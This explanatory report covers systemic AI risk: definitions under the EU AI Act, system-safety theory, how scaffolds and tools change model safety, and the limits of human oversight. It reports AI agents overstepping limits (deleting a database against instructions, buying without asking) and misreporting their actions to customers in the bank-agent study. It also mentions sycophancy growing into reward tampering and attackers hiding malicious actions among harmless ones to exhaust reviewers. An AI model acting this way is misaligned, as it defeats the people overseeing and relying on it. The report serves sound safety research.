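# How deployment, governance and verification change the systemic risk of capable AI systems

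## What makes an AI risk systemic, and why does the surrounding system matter?

Systemic risk is the risk of harm that spreads across many organisations or people, or that impairs a system many depend on. Economists developed the idea to explain banking crises. Lawmakers and researchers now apply it to AI, mostly to general-purpose models, which power chat assistants and which companies build into their own products for tasks as varied as writing code and answering customers.

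A model's systemic risk depends partly on its capability, meaning what it can do on specified tasks, apart from any particular use. It also depends on the deployment context: the task a company gives the model, its tools and permissions, its users, and the other systems it connects to. Safeguards are measures around the model to prevent, detect, limit or reverse harm. Researchers disagree about how much weight to give the model and how much to give everything around it, partly because "systemic" has two main meanings in current use.

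### Two meanings of systemic risk

The older meaning of systemic risk comes from finance and is about connections between institutions. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) traces it to the bank runs of the 1930s, when local bank failures set off failures across the financial system. Research on those runs led to Kaufman and Scott's widely cited definition of systemic risk as the chance that an entire system breaks down, rather than just one of its parts. After the 2008 crisis, the legal scholar Steven Schwarcz emphasized how one event can start a chain of losses that passes from institution to institution.

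*Artificial intelligence and systemic risk* (Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues, 2025), a report from the scientific committee of the EU's financial stability watchdog, lists five sources of systemic risk. Banks owe money on demand but hold assets they cannot sell quickly. Many institutions hold the same assets, so one shock hits them all. Institutions also owe each other money. Some services, such as card payments, have very few suppliers. Finally, debt magnifies both booms and busts. As an example of too few suppliers, the report gives the faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike that took down millions of Windows devices, each of which had to be repaired by hand. That failure did not involve AI, but Cecchetti and colleagues judge that AI can add to all five sources. If many banks rely on one model, a single flaw can make them fail together. Traditional stress tests, which track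 what banks owe one another, do not capture that well.

Simultaneous failures are different from failures that spread from firm to firm. Ten firms that use the same faulty model can all fail at once without any of them harming another. A failure spreads only if one firm's wrong output becomes another firm's input.

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, instead defines systemic risk by the model's capabilities. Its definitions article (European Commission, *Article 3*) limits the term to risk that is "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those shown by the most advanced models. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, through the model's reach or through harm to, for example, health, security or fundamental rights. And it must be able to spread at scale along the value chain, into the products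 other companies build on the model. The law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps), and the classification brings extra duties for the developer. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the Act in July 2026 but did not change the definition of systemic risk.

On the reading of "specific" that Hacker and colleagues think prevails, a risk counts as systemic only if the most advanced models make it markedly greater than older models do. A risk that is high but about equal in both does not count.

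The two meanings can therefore give opposite answers about the same problem, such as hallucination, the tendency of language models to state false things with confidence. Hacker and colleagues count hallucination as systemic once it happens at scale, because masses of people read plausible falsehoods, other companies' products inherit them, and trust in shared sources of information declines in a way that later corrections do not easily repair. It barely fits the AI Act's definition, because it is hardly specific to the most advanced models and tends to become less frequent as models improve. One comparison they cite put the rate at 40% for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and 29% for its successor GPT-4, both long since overtaken. Hacker and colleagues see one narrow argument for including it, which is that a better model may hallucinate less often but more convincingly, so readers are more likely to act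 on its errors. The EU's Code of Practice, guidance that developers can sign to help show compliance, includes hallucination among the things they should consider, but not on its short list of specified systemic risks.

Their own scheme sorts AI systemic risk by where it arises, in four levels:

1. Single-model risk comes from one model that sits under hundreds of applications. If a leading language model has a bias, the bias turns up in hiring, lending and content moderation at once.
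2. Multi-model risk comes from different models that fail in step, for instance because their developers trained them on similar data. Trading firms whose models react alike to bad news would all sell together.
3. Model-platform risk arises when a large platform distributes or amplifies what a model produces. Their example is Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, which produced intimate images of people without their consent at scale.
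4. Model-institution risk arises when police forces, governments or banks build a model into their decisions. A policing model that learns from biased records sends patrols back to the neighbourhoods that officers already over-police.

An old or small model can cause harm at any of these levels. People have already used image models well behind the frontier to make large numbers of fake nude pictures.

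*International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses "systemic risk" in another sense, as a heading for effects on jobs and on human autonomy. The broad sense, harm that spreads or that impairs something many depend on, covers most of what these writers mean.

### Safety as a property of the whole system

The view that risk comes mainly from the surrounding system is older than today's AI. It was developed by people who studied accidents in aircraft, power plants and medical machines, and its best-known advocate is the engineer Nancy Leveson. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) restates Leveson's lessons for AI, beginning with "High reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety." A part is reliable if it consistently meets its specification, while safety is a property of the whole system and emerges from how parts, operators, organisations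 and rules interact.

A fatal crash in Florida in 2016 shows the difference. A Tesla on Autopilot drove into a lorry crossing the road. American investigators found that the car's control system was never designed to recognise a lorry crossing its path, so in the narrow sense it had not malfunctioned. They also found that the design let drivers stop paying attention for long stretches. Either shortcoming alone might not have been fatal. Dobbe proposes two possible remedies: redesigning the vision system to detect such lorries, or allowing its use only where its mistakes cannot lead to danger. The second makes the system safer without making the part more reliable, which is what Leveson means by saying that reliability is "not necessary" for safety.

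A component's good record in one system can be poor evidence of how it will perform in another. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the Boeing 737 MAX. Boeing argued to regulators that a new subsystem in the plane had already performed well in a military tanker. But the MAX version differed in important ways that nobody explained to pilots, and a series of fatal accidents followed.

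The sociologist Charles Perrow had reached a related and gloomier conclusion in *Normal Accidents* (1984), a book that grew out of the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Perrow placed systems on two scales, complexity and coupling. In a complex system, parts can affect each other in ways that nobody planned and that operators cannot readily see. In a tightly coupled system, steps follow each other quickly in a fixed order, leaving no time to pause or improvise. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so a problem in one department can go unfixed for a week without hurting the others. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple. A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled, and Perrow argued that small failures in such a system will sooner or later combine faster than anyone can understand them. He called such accidents "normal" because they follow from the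 structure of the system, even if they are rare. Extra safety devices do not always help, since each one adds new connections.

AI agents can push a system along both scales. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps by using tools and acting on the results. When agents act within seconds on output from other software, the system has less slack and more ways for one part to disturb another.

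Kroll and colleagues accept that accidents can happen when every component works as intended, but they do not think this makes accidents inevitable, as readers often conclude. They argue that before disasters such as Challenger, Bhopal and Fukushima, the hazards were well known, but social, political and economic pressures kept organisations from acting on them. If they are right, management and regulation can prevent more accidents than Perrow's theory suggests, and an AI company can have excellent test scores and still have a dangerous culture.

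Dobbe (2025), in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, calls "safe general-purpose AI" an oxymoron. On this view, engineers can design safety only into a specific system, and a general-purpose model is not yet part of one.

### The case for looking at the model first

Regulators cannot easily assess a general-purpose model in every setting where it is used. It goes into thousands of settings that its developer never sees, and no authority could inspect them all. Regulators can inspect the model itself before release.

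Severity is another reason. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, compares the risks of wide use with those of frontier capability. A biased chat assistant may nudge each user only slightly, but across millions of users the nudges can add up and affect society. Röttger and colleagues think harm of this kind is almost certainly happening already, and they stress that a model need not be advanced to cause it. Yet they also judge that reach alone does not plausibly cause catastrophes. A model that helps someone make a biological weapon or attack computer networks might cause one, although there is no consensus on how probable that is. Having a good surrounding system in most places offers little protection against such dangers, because one malicious user, or one copy of the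 model with its safeguards removed, may be enough. Bengio and colleagues likewise narrowed their 2026 report to risks at the frontier, because they considered uncertainty high there and rigorous analysis especially valuable.

The two camps disagree less than their main claims suggest. Hacker and colleagues accept that a threshold of capability or computing power can be sound policy, because it gives companies a clear rule, spares small firms and directs enforcement at the most likely sources of trouble. They object that the AI Act builds the threshold into the definition of the risk. A model can then stop being "systemic" merely because a rival has overtaken it, even though its users and its harms are the same. Kroll and colleagues call tests of a model's bias or robustness necessary but not sufficient.

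The Act also takes a model's surroundings into account. According to the European Commission's *Recital 110*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, systemic risk grows with capability and reach, and varies with the model's autonomy, its access to tools and how its developer releases it. Under the European Commission's *Recital 111*, a model can instead be classified as posing systemic risk because its reach gives it a large market impact, which is hard to reconcile with a definition that requires high-impact capabilities. Röttger and colleagues did not study deployment in hospitals, infrastructure and finance, but acknowledge that it may also create systemic risk.

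It is still disputed whether some capabilities are so dangerous that no realistic surrounding system could contain them. Kroll and colleagues decline to discuss AI as a disaster in itself, and they regard talk of hypothetical future systems as a distraction from present ones. This is the weakest part of their case, because Leveson defines a hazard as a state that leads to an accident under worst-case outside conditions, and an analysis using that definition should count a dangerous capability that anyone can rent or download among those conditions. The accident record is, however, strong evidence against the claim that testing a model alone can show a deployment to be safe.

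### The capability-control gap

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, published in October, put the two sides into one expression, the capability-control gap:

*G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t)*

*C_AI* stands for the actions with real consequences that AI systems can take at time *t* in a given deployment. *C_control* stands for the combined capacity of developers, institutions, governments and technical safeguards to evaluate, monitor, constrain and interrupt those actions. The gap between the two widens if *C_AI* grows faster than *C_control*.

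Nobody can currently compute *G*, as Sienicki and Sienicki themselves insist, because capability and control have no common unit. If a capability index rises from 60 to 70 while a control index rises from 50 to 55, the gap grows from 10 to 15. If control is instead measured in units a third the size, it rises from 150 to 165 and the gap moves from −90 to −95, so the same events look like an improvement. Rescaling both indices to run from 0 to 1 does not help, because the result still depends on the choice of scale. The subtraction would be meaningful only if someone stated capability as the demands it places on particular safeguards, and then measured those safeguards against the same demands.

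Even a sound measure of the gap would not by itself show whether a deployment is safe, because the gap may widen and still leave a comfortable margin, or hold steady at a level that was unsafe from the start. A single score could also hide a missing barrier in one place if better monitoring elsewhere offset it in the total. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore treat the gap as shorthand for a practical question: under what conditions do a given deployment's safeguards stop providing enough evidence, constraint and opportunity to intervene? They exclude recovery after a catastrophe from *C_control* and account for it separately.

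### Five factors of harm

A more modest device splits the harm from one deployment into pieces that an organisation could, in principle, count. It is an illustration, and nobody has validated it as a model of risk:

*Expected harm = number of consequential actions × error rate × share of errors not caught × spread of each error × damage left after repair*

Suppose an insurer's AI agent changes 100,000 customer records a month and gets 1% of them wrong, making 1,000 errors. Checks catch 90% of the errors, so 100 get through. Each of those affects three customers on average, and each affected customer still loses €50 after the insurer corrects the error. The total harm is €15,000 a month.

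| Factor | What mostly sets it | How the other side enters |
|---|---|---|
| Number of consequential actions | Surroundings: what the organisation delegates and permits | A more capable model invites more delegation |
| Error rate | Model | Unclear tasks, poor data and badly designed tools raise it |
| Share of errors not caught | Surroundings: human oversight and automatic checks | Fluent, plausible errors are harder to spot |
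| Spread of each error | Surroundings: connections, shared suppliers, number of users | Copies of one model tend to repeat the same mistake |
| Damage left after repair | Surroundings: backups, speed of response, compensation | Some actions a model can take are irreversible |

For a past month, the multiplication is true by construction. Each factor after the first is a ratio of one count to the count before it (errors per action, uncaught errors per error, and so on), so everything cancels except the total damage. Forecasting is harder because the factors are not independent. Suppose the insurer buys a better model that halves the error rate to 0.5%. Because the model is better, the insurer gives it four times as many records, and the overstretched reviewers now catch 80% of errors instead of 90%. Of 2,000 errors, 400 get through, and with the same spread and the same €50, the harm quadruples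 to €60,000. With the old workload and the old checks, it would have halved.

If the subtle errors that reviewers miss are also the ones that spread furthest, an average taken over all errors will understate how far the missed errors spread. Kroll and colleagues, drawing on Perrow, describe a similar mistake in older industries, where engineers multiplied small failure probabilities for separate components and then ignored the tiny result. Sienicki and Sienicki object to any universal multiplication of risk factors, since different routes to harm work differently. For example, a model that competently does what a criminal asks has made no error in the ordinary sense, so the formula returns zero for deliberate misuse unless such actions are counted as errors.

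## Does the same model carry the same risk in every deployment?

The same model does not carry the same risk in every deployment, because its surroundings affect both what its mistakes can do and how it behaves. If the insurer's model only suggested corrections in a chat window, a clerk would read each suggestion before changing anything and could ignore a wrong one. If the model has a tool that writes to the database, the same mistake changes a customer's policy. Credentials, meaning stored passwords and keys, let the model act in the company's name. Memory can carry an error into next month's work, and other agents may act on the model's output before any person sees it. According to *Boiling the Frog* (2026), a safety benchmark for agents, the environment in a chat test is usually inert, meaning the model cannot alter files, change permissions or leave anything behind except its answer.

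### Context, affordances and permissions

In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) look for ways to keep people able to direct and stop AI systems. They concentrate on three factors outside the model, which are deployment context, affordances and permissions. They use "deployment context" narrowly to mean the use case plus the environment. An army might use a model to transcribe archive documents or to help select targets. Both uses have a military environment, but only target selection is high-stakes. Affordances are the system's means of affecting the world, such as internet access, an email account or the ability to run code. Permissions set what the system may do with those means. An agent with access to a social media site may be permitted to read posts but not publish them, and permission to publish is useless without access to the site.

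Stix and colleagues advise giving a system only the affordances and permissions its task requires, a rule known in computer security as least privilege. Two of their examples show why it helps to have software enforce the rule instead of relying on instructions or training. One agent deleted an entire database although its instructions told it not to modify the code. OpenAI's Operator bought a product when the user had asked it only to find the cheapest option, even though OpenAI had trained it to ask before making purchases.

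They focus on an agent's surroundings, such as its tools and accounts, because an organisation can list these today, whereas researchers do not agree on which capabilities could lead to a loss of control, or at what level. They acknowledge that restrictions make an agent less useful, so economic pressure will push companies to loosen them. They also acknowledge that a much more capable future system might talk people into granting it more access, or find a way round the limits, so how well the restrictions work depends partly on the model's capabilities.

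### Capability added after training

Surroundings can also make a model more capable. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, call such improvements "non-model gains" and describe three kinds:

- Inference gain comes from spending more computation on each answer. With one such technique, a small Qwen model performed about as well as larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini.
- Systems gain comes from tools and from the scaffold, the software around a model that gives it prompts, tools, memory and a way of dividing work. Many researchers call it a harness. Google's Big Sleep, which joined a language model to a code browser and a debugger, was the first agent of its kind to discover a "zero-day", a security flaw that the software's makers did not know about.
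- Asset gain comes from things the developer does not have, such as classified data or a government's list of undisclosed software flaws.

A developer's tests before release can miss these gains. Building a scaffold costs far less than training a model, so many more people can do it, and once someone publishes a good method, others can freely copy it. Most products built on a model do not extend what AI can do, but the developer cannot predict all the ones that will.

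One objection is that the base model still sets the limit, since many of the striking demonstrations, including Big Sleep, used models at or near the frontier. Goemans and colleagues agree that testing models remains necessary, but reply that improvements outside the model let more people reach dangerous capabilities even if the upper limit doesn't change. On either view, a test of the bare model gives only a minimum for what it can do, and how much more it can do depends on what others build around it.

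### Do refusals survive the move to tools?

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and do most of that training and testing on text. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) tested whether the refusals hold when a model can call tools. They wrote matched versions of requests in finance, healthcare, education and law, including one for plain chat and one that invited the model to use tools, for example to retrieve a patient's record. A tool call counted as unsafe if it broke one of 20 fixed rules, such as by requesting protected data or entering "skip_approval" where the tool asked for an approval number.

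Depending on the model, between 10% and 52% of the harmful requests it had refused in chat led to an unsafe call once it had tools. The 10% figure makes that model look safer than it was, because it called a tool on only 11% of all harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe. Safety reminders in the instructions cut the rate of unsafe calls from 25% to 3% for Google's Gemma 3, but only from 63% to 39% for Qwen3-14B.

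All five models were open and either modest in size or older in design, and the tool versions differed from the chat versions in wording as well as in tools. But *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) gives a reason to think the tools themselves matter. Much of the change in refusal already appears when a tool is merely visible to a model, before anyone tells the model to act. The models still detect that a request is harmful, but this detection leads to refusal less reliably.

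*Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026) found that putting the same model in a harness could raise, lower or barely change how often it complied with harmful requests, depending on the harness.

### Six models in four set-ups

Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, measured the effect of scaffolds on a larger scale. The study covered six models in their February 2026 versions: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, Mistral Large 2 and DeepSeek V3.2. Four benchmarks tested social bias, truthfulness, sycophancy (agreeing with users to please them) and the ability to refuse harmful requests without refusing harmless ones. Each model answered the items directly and through three scaffolds:

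- In ReAct, the model alternates between reasoning and using tools, here a calculator, a scratchpad and a text search.
- In the multi-agent scaffold, a second copy of the model criticises the draft answer, and the first copy may revise it once.
- In map-reduce, the model splits the question into parts, separate calls answer the parts, and a final call combines the results.

Gringras registered the main hypotheses in advance and analysed 60,112 scored answers. The share of safe answers was 75.9% without a scaffold, 75.1% with ReAct, 75.0% with the multi-agent scaffold and 68.6% with map-reduce. Map-reduce lowered measured safety by 7.3 points, or about one extra unsafe answer in every 14. Scaffold type explained 0.5% of the variance in outcomes, while the choice of benchmark explained 15.1%.

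The benchmark figure largely reflects how hard the tests are, so those two percentages don't show that scaffolds hardly matter. Without a scaffold, models passed 90.8% of the bias items and only 33.8% of the sycophancy items.

The scaffold figure is small because the averages of the four set-ups vary far less than individual answers do. When every answer is either safe or unsafe and a share *p* is safe, the total variance is *p*(1 − *p*), which here is about 0.737 × 0.263, or 0.194. The variance between the four averages is about 0.0009, roughly 0.4% of the total and close to the published figure. Even so, one of the four set-ups produces one extra unsafe answer in every 14.

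Averages also hide changes that cancel out. The sycophancy results show this best:

| Model | Non-sycophantic answers, direct | With map-reduce | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49.0% | 32.2% | −16.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.6% | 30.4% | −4.2 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 32.2% | 33.4% | +1.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 42.5% | 45.8% | +3.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 11.0% | 29.8% | +18.8 |
| All five | 33.8% | 34.2% | +0.4 |

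When asked directly, Opus resisted pressure from users more than four times as often as Llama. Under map-reduce, Opus resisted less often and Llama more often, which left them nearly level on the same items. These two changes add up to 35.6 points, but the average across models barely moved. The average therefore understates the change that a company would see if it deployed Opus under map-reduce.

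Part of the score loss under map-reduce comes from the test format. Most items were multiple-choice, and the scaffold usually dropped the answer options when it split up a question. When Gringras restored the options for 200 bias and truthfulness items, four models regained 40% to 91% of what they had lost, and Llama regained nothing. In a separate experiment, switching safety items from multiple-choice to open-ended questions raised scores by about 5 to 20 points, though the two formats also needed different scoring methods.

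Gringras recommends checking which instructions reach each call inside a scaffold, and warns against basing a release decision on one combined safety score. The estimated reliability of such a score was 0.251 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.879, so the score could be anywhere from useless to very good.

These results are weak evidence about catastrophic harm. None of the tests covered deliberate deception by a model or help with weapons or cyberattacks, and none of the scaffolds had a tool that could affect anything outside the test. A model could give fair answers about social groups and still help someone break into a network. Average scores on ordinary questions are also a poor guide to rare actions with enormous consequences.

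Gringras argues that if even these simple properties depend on format and scaffold, the results of tests for dangerous ones may too. That is a reason to doubt existing tests, but it does not show whether they overstate or understate the risk. Sycophancy may also be linked more directly to dangerous behavior, since other researchers have found that sycophancy learned in training can grow into more serious cheating, such as a model tampering with its own reward. But Gringras concedes that agreeing with a user's opinions may be a different kind of sycophancy.

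### When agents can break rules

*The Harness Is the Model* (Huyut, 2026) tested agents that took actions in a simulated bank whose rules paraphrase EU law. Four open models each handled 156 cases in each of five harnesses, for 3,120 episodes in all. On average, the agents handled 87.3% to 92.1% of cases correctly, depending on the harness.

Some differences were again larger than the average. The model qwen3.8-flash-next ranked first of the four models when a second copy of itself reviewed each action, getting 93.6% right, but last when it had to search for the bank's policy instead of being given the text, getting 82.1% right. The evidence that harness effects differ between models was suggestive but not conclusive (p = 0.07).

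Attack benchmarks give different impressions of whether the model or the harness matters more. In *HarnessRisk* (2026), the same model could be more than four times less safe under a different harness. In *ActBench* (2026), changing the model affected unsafe behaviour more than changing the harness did. With the model held fixed, attacks succeeded at least 73.7% of the time in every harness. Both results can be true, because a harness may make a large difference to one model's safety and still leave another model unsafe.

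*V³AST-Bench* (2026) reports that the choice of harness affected safety more for stronger coding models than for weaker ones. If that holds elsewhere, testing a model in its actual harness will become more important as models improve.

### How much of performance belongs to the model?

Other researchers have divided performance, as opposed to safety, between model and scaffold. Bulut (2026), in *Model or Scaffold?*, analysed public results from two benchmarks for coding and terminal work, SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2.0. The analysis treats an agent's ability as a sum:

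*ability = model effect + scaffold effect + pair effect*

The pair effect is whatever the model and scaffold do not explain separately, for example because a scaffold suits one model unusually well. In *MedicalHarness*, Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026) ran an experiment in which five open models each attempted 107 medical tasks three times in each of five harnesses, for a total of 8,025 episodes.

| Data | Model | Scaffold | Pair | Run-to-run variation |
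|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, all 166 runs (Bulut) | 53% | 38% | 9% | not separated |
| SWE-bench Verified, 35 overlapping runs (Bulut) | 81% (54–93) | 14% (2–39) | 5% (2–14) | not separated |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, all 143 runs (Bulut) | 88% (82–93) | 8% (4–14) | 4% (2–6) | not separated |
| Medical tasks (Wang and colleagues) | 58% | 12% | 12% | 18% |

The brackets give bootstrap intervals, which estimate uncertainty by repeating the analysis on simulated data. The first two rows differ so much because 93 of the 111 models on SWE-bench Verified appear in only one scaffold, which makes it impossible to separate the model's effect from the scaffold's in those cases. Restricting the analysis to models and scaffolds that overlap removes much of this problem but leaves only 35 runs, so the interval for the scaffold's share is wide, from 2% to 39%. Terminal-Bench has more overlap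 and narrower intervals. On both benchmarks, teams chose which models to pair with which scaffolds, so Bulut does not treat the effects as causal.

Wang and colleagues avoided that problem by running every combination, but the share of variance from each source differed widely by task. When agents had to find facts in long patient histories, the harness and its interaction with the model made up 40% of the variance. In clinical data workflows, where agents rarely succeeded, run-to-run variation alone made up 40%. No harness was best for every model and task. On calculation and record-search tasks, harnesses usually differed more in how often the agent delivered an answer than in how good its answers were.

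Bulut's 14% and Gringras's 0.5% are not comparable. Bulut divides up differences in ability between agents, setting task difficulty aside, while Gringras divides up the variance in individual answers, most of which comes from the test items and from chance. The model's share also depends on which models are compared. The SWE-bench runs date from October 2023 to September 2026, so much of that share may reflect three years of progress in models. For a company choosing between two current models, the scaffold could matter more than these figures suggest.

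### What a test of the bare model can show

Capability carries over fairly well from one scaffold to another. On Terminal-Bench, Bulut estimated the strength of 25 models without using any results from one standard scaffold, and the estimates had a 0.95 correlation with the models' performance in that scaffold. When both the model and the scaffold had appeared in other runs, predictions of an agent's success rate were off by 4 to 7 points on average. Testing a model by itself is therefore a reasonable way to compare models and to detect a dangerous capability. Such a test cannot show that a capability is absent, because a better scaffold may bring it out.

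Such a test can also expose weaknesses that no scaffold will fix. In Huyut's bank, models in every harness misapplied the 14-day limit for withdrawing from a loan. Having a second copy of the model review the work did not help, probably because the copy made the same mistake with dates.

Safety behaviour carries over less dependably between deployments. Testers need to use the actual model, scaffold, tools and permissions to check whether an agent refuses harmful requests, follows rules and resists attacks, and they need to test again when any of those components changes. They should read the log of actions as well as the conversation. In an exploratory analysis, Huyut found that in 26% of violations the agent told the customer it had not taken an action that it had just taken, so anyone reading only the conversation would have recorded a correct refusal.

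How much damage a failure could do depends on the agent's accounts and permissions and on what other systems rely on them. Benchmark scores don't show this potential damage, but an organisation can examine all of these factors before it runs any tests.

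## How much protection does human oversight give?

In human oversight, people watch, approve, correct or stop what an AI system does. They catch some errors and miss many. In three experiments published in 2026, people caught 14% of dangerous commands, 39% of hidden defects in computer code and 54% of wrong answers to research questions. The tasks differ too much for these results to be ranked, but all three are far below the 90% that the insurer's checks caught in the earlier example. How much people catch depends on what they can see, how often they have to look, and how well they know the work.

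### Approving, monitoring and reviewing

A person can approve each action before an agent takes it, watch the agent and interrupt when something looks wrong, or review the results afterwards. Each form makes different demands:

| Form | What the person must see | What the person must know | What the person must be able to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving each action | The exact action and what it will change | Whether the action is safe and the task needs it | Refuse it, or offer an alternative |
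| Monitoring with power to interrupt | A live signal that shows when work goes off course | What normal work looks like | Stop the agent before the next irreversible step |
| Reviewing afterwards | The result and a record of how the agent reached it | How to do the task properly | Undo the effects, or keep others from relying on the result |

In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a report for the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh (2026) argue that companies tend to provide what the last column describes and neglect the other two. A confirmation prompt is easier to build than a usable account of what the agent has done. They also discuss steering, or setting an agent's instructions and limits before it starts. In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) call measures taken beforehand or in real time "control" and distinguish them from oversight.

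Passi and Singh observed a biology laboratory that was testing agents on ordinary research tasks. In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The agent used one fly to represent the whole group, when it should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged across the flies. That fly's speeds happened to be close to the group's, so the answer passed the numerical check, and the researchers found the mistake only when they reviewed how the agent had worked.

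Such a review can take longer than the task justifies. In another case that Passi and Singh describe, five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages, totaling 7,230 words, to answer one trivia question about the birthplaces of American presidents.

People monitoring an agent need something quicker to read. One researcher in the laboratory used a plot of a walking fly's two front legs. The legs move alternately, so one line should rise as the other falls, and if it doesn't, the agent has already made a mistake. But the plot can still look plausible when every label is off by one video frame, which can happen if the agent mixes up a programming language that counts from zero with one that counts from one.

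### Approval fatigue

Approval is the only one of these forms in which a person must agree to every action before it happens, and it is also the most tiring. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, originally asked users for permission before running commands or changing files. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (Anthropic, 2026) reported in March that users approved 93% of these requests, and described "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. By August the figure was 97%, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026).

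If one command in a thousand is dangerous, a perfect reviewer will approve 99.9% of them, so a high approval rate does not prove that people are careless. Better evidence comes from an Anthropic experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who thought they were in a general coding study. Partway through each session, Anthropic changed the wording of one ordinary request to show a clearly dangerous command, though nothing dangerous could run. The testers refused it 143 times (13.6%). They caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Fatigue is the natural explanation, but some of the drop may occur because people who click quickly reach their fiftieth request sooner.

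Anthropic had a stake in this result, because it was about to replace manual approval with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also worked in a test environment, and people protecting their own company's files might be more careful. But Anthropic also found that 62% of users had at some point weakened the approval step, either by turning off permission checks or by telling the agent not to ask again about shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off.

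### Why reviewing everything can be less safe

Suppose an agent proposes 100 actions, of which 5 are harmful. A filter sends the 20 riskiest to a reviewer, including 4 of the harmful ones. With only 20 decisions to make, the reviewer catches 90% of the harmful actions sent for review, stopping 3.6 on average. If the reviewer has to check all 100 instead, fatigue lowers the catch rate to 50%, and the reviewer stops 2.5 on average.

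Reviewing everything would be better only if the reviewer still caught more than 72% of the harmful actions (3.6 out of 5). The filter also has to be reasonably good. If it sent the alert reviewer only 2 of the 5 harmful actions, that reviewer would stop 1.8 on average, fewer than the tired one.

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated this trade-off with 125 actions that a coding agent might propose, such as installing a package or deleting a folder. Fixed rules and an AI model scored each action for risk, and every action above a chosen score went to a simulated reviewer. The reviewer is perfect for the first *C* reviews and then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further review, down to a minimum of 20%:

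*reliability after n reviews = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − C))*

With *C* = 25, reliability is 50% after 50 reviews and reaches its minimum after 65.

| Reviews before fatigue (*C*) | Safest share of actions to review | Dangerous actions missed at that share | Dangerous actions missed when reviewing all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

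The safest share is high partly because Turan chose hard cases, in which a person ought to approve or block 83 of the 125 actions. In ordinary work, where most actions are harmless, the safest share would probably be much lower. No real reviewer took part, and Turan says the result follows from the assumed fatigue curve. The definition of a dangerous action is also uncertain. Three AI personas standing in for human reviewers agreed only moderately on which actions were risky, scoring 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

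An attacker could exploit the same weakness by hiding one malicious action among many harmless ones. In the simulation, a cautious policy sent 88% of routine actions to the reviewer. After 50 harmless actions, the reviewer had handled about 44, exceeding its capacity of 25, and the attack succeeded about 40% of the time. Under a policy that sent only 26% of routine actions, the reviewer stayed within capacity until the attacker had added about 100 harmless actions. With 250, the attack succeeded equally often under both policies.

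The catch rates of Anthropic's testers suggest that the rate assumed for a fresh reviewer in this model is much too high. If we use the testers' rates in the earlier example, a reviewer who sees only the 20 filtered actions catches 17% of the 4 harmful ones, or 0.68 on average. A reviewer who sees all 100 actions, catching 17% of the harmful ones in the first half and 5% in the second, stops about 0.55. Filtering still stops slightly more, but more than four of the five harmful actions get through either way. For reviewers like these, the low initial catch rate matters more than fatigue.

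### Confidence without detection

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) studied why people miss errors even when they check. Each of the 36 participants completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it contained a defect that made the supplied tests fail, and in two it contained a "silent" defect that the tests did not catch. The researchers had warned participants that the tests covered only basic functions. Participants could read and edit the code, run their own examples and question the agent.

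Participants fixed the defect in 28 of the 71 silent-defect tasks with usable results. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed it, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5.

In 65 of the 71 tasks, they checked the agent's work beyond the required tests, but they often checked the wrong things. They examined a risk specific to the task in 40 cases, produced evidence that exposed the defect in 35, recognised it in 30 and fixed it in 26. They fixed two more defects by other routes. In one task, the code was supposed to subtract refunds from a customer's bill but ignored them. Rerunning the supplied example would not reveal this, but entering one charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero.

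More skilled programmers fixed more of the silent defects. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents had no detectable effect, so a company choosing overseers should probably look for people who know the work, even if they are new to the tool. The overall figure of 39% depends heavily on which defects the researchers planted, since participants fixed 75% of one kind and 8% of another. Some participants said they would have checked more carefully if the stakes had been higher.

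People had similar trouble with an agent that browses the web. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies. In the first, 12 employees of a large technology firm used Microsoft's Magentic-UI. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium, and ten of the twelve results were wrong. The most common error, which occurred six times, was that the agent could not find the price for a child and estimated it. Three people noticed, but none of them reached the right answer.

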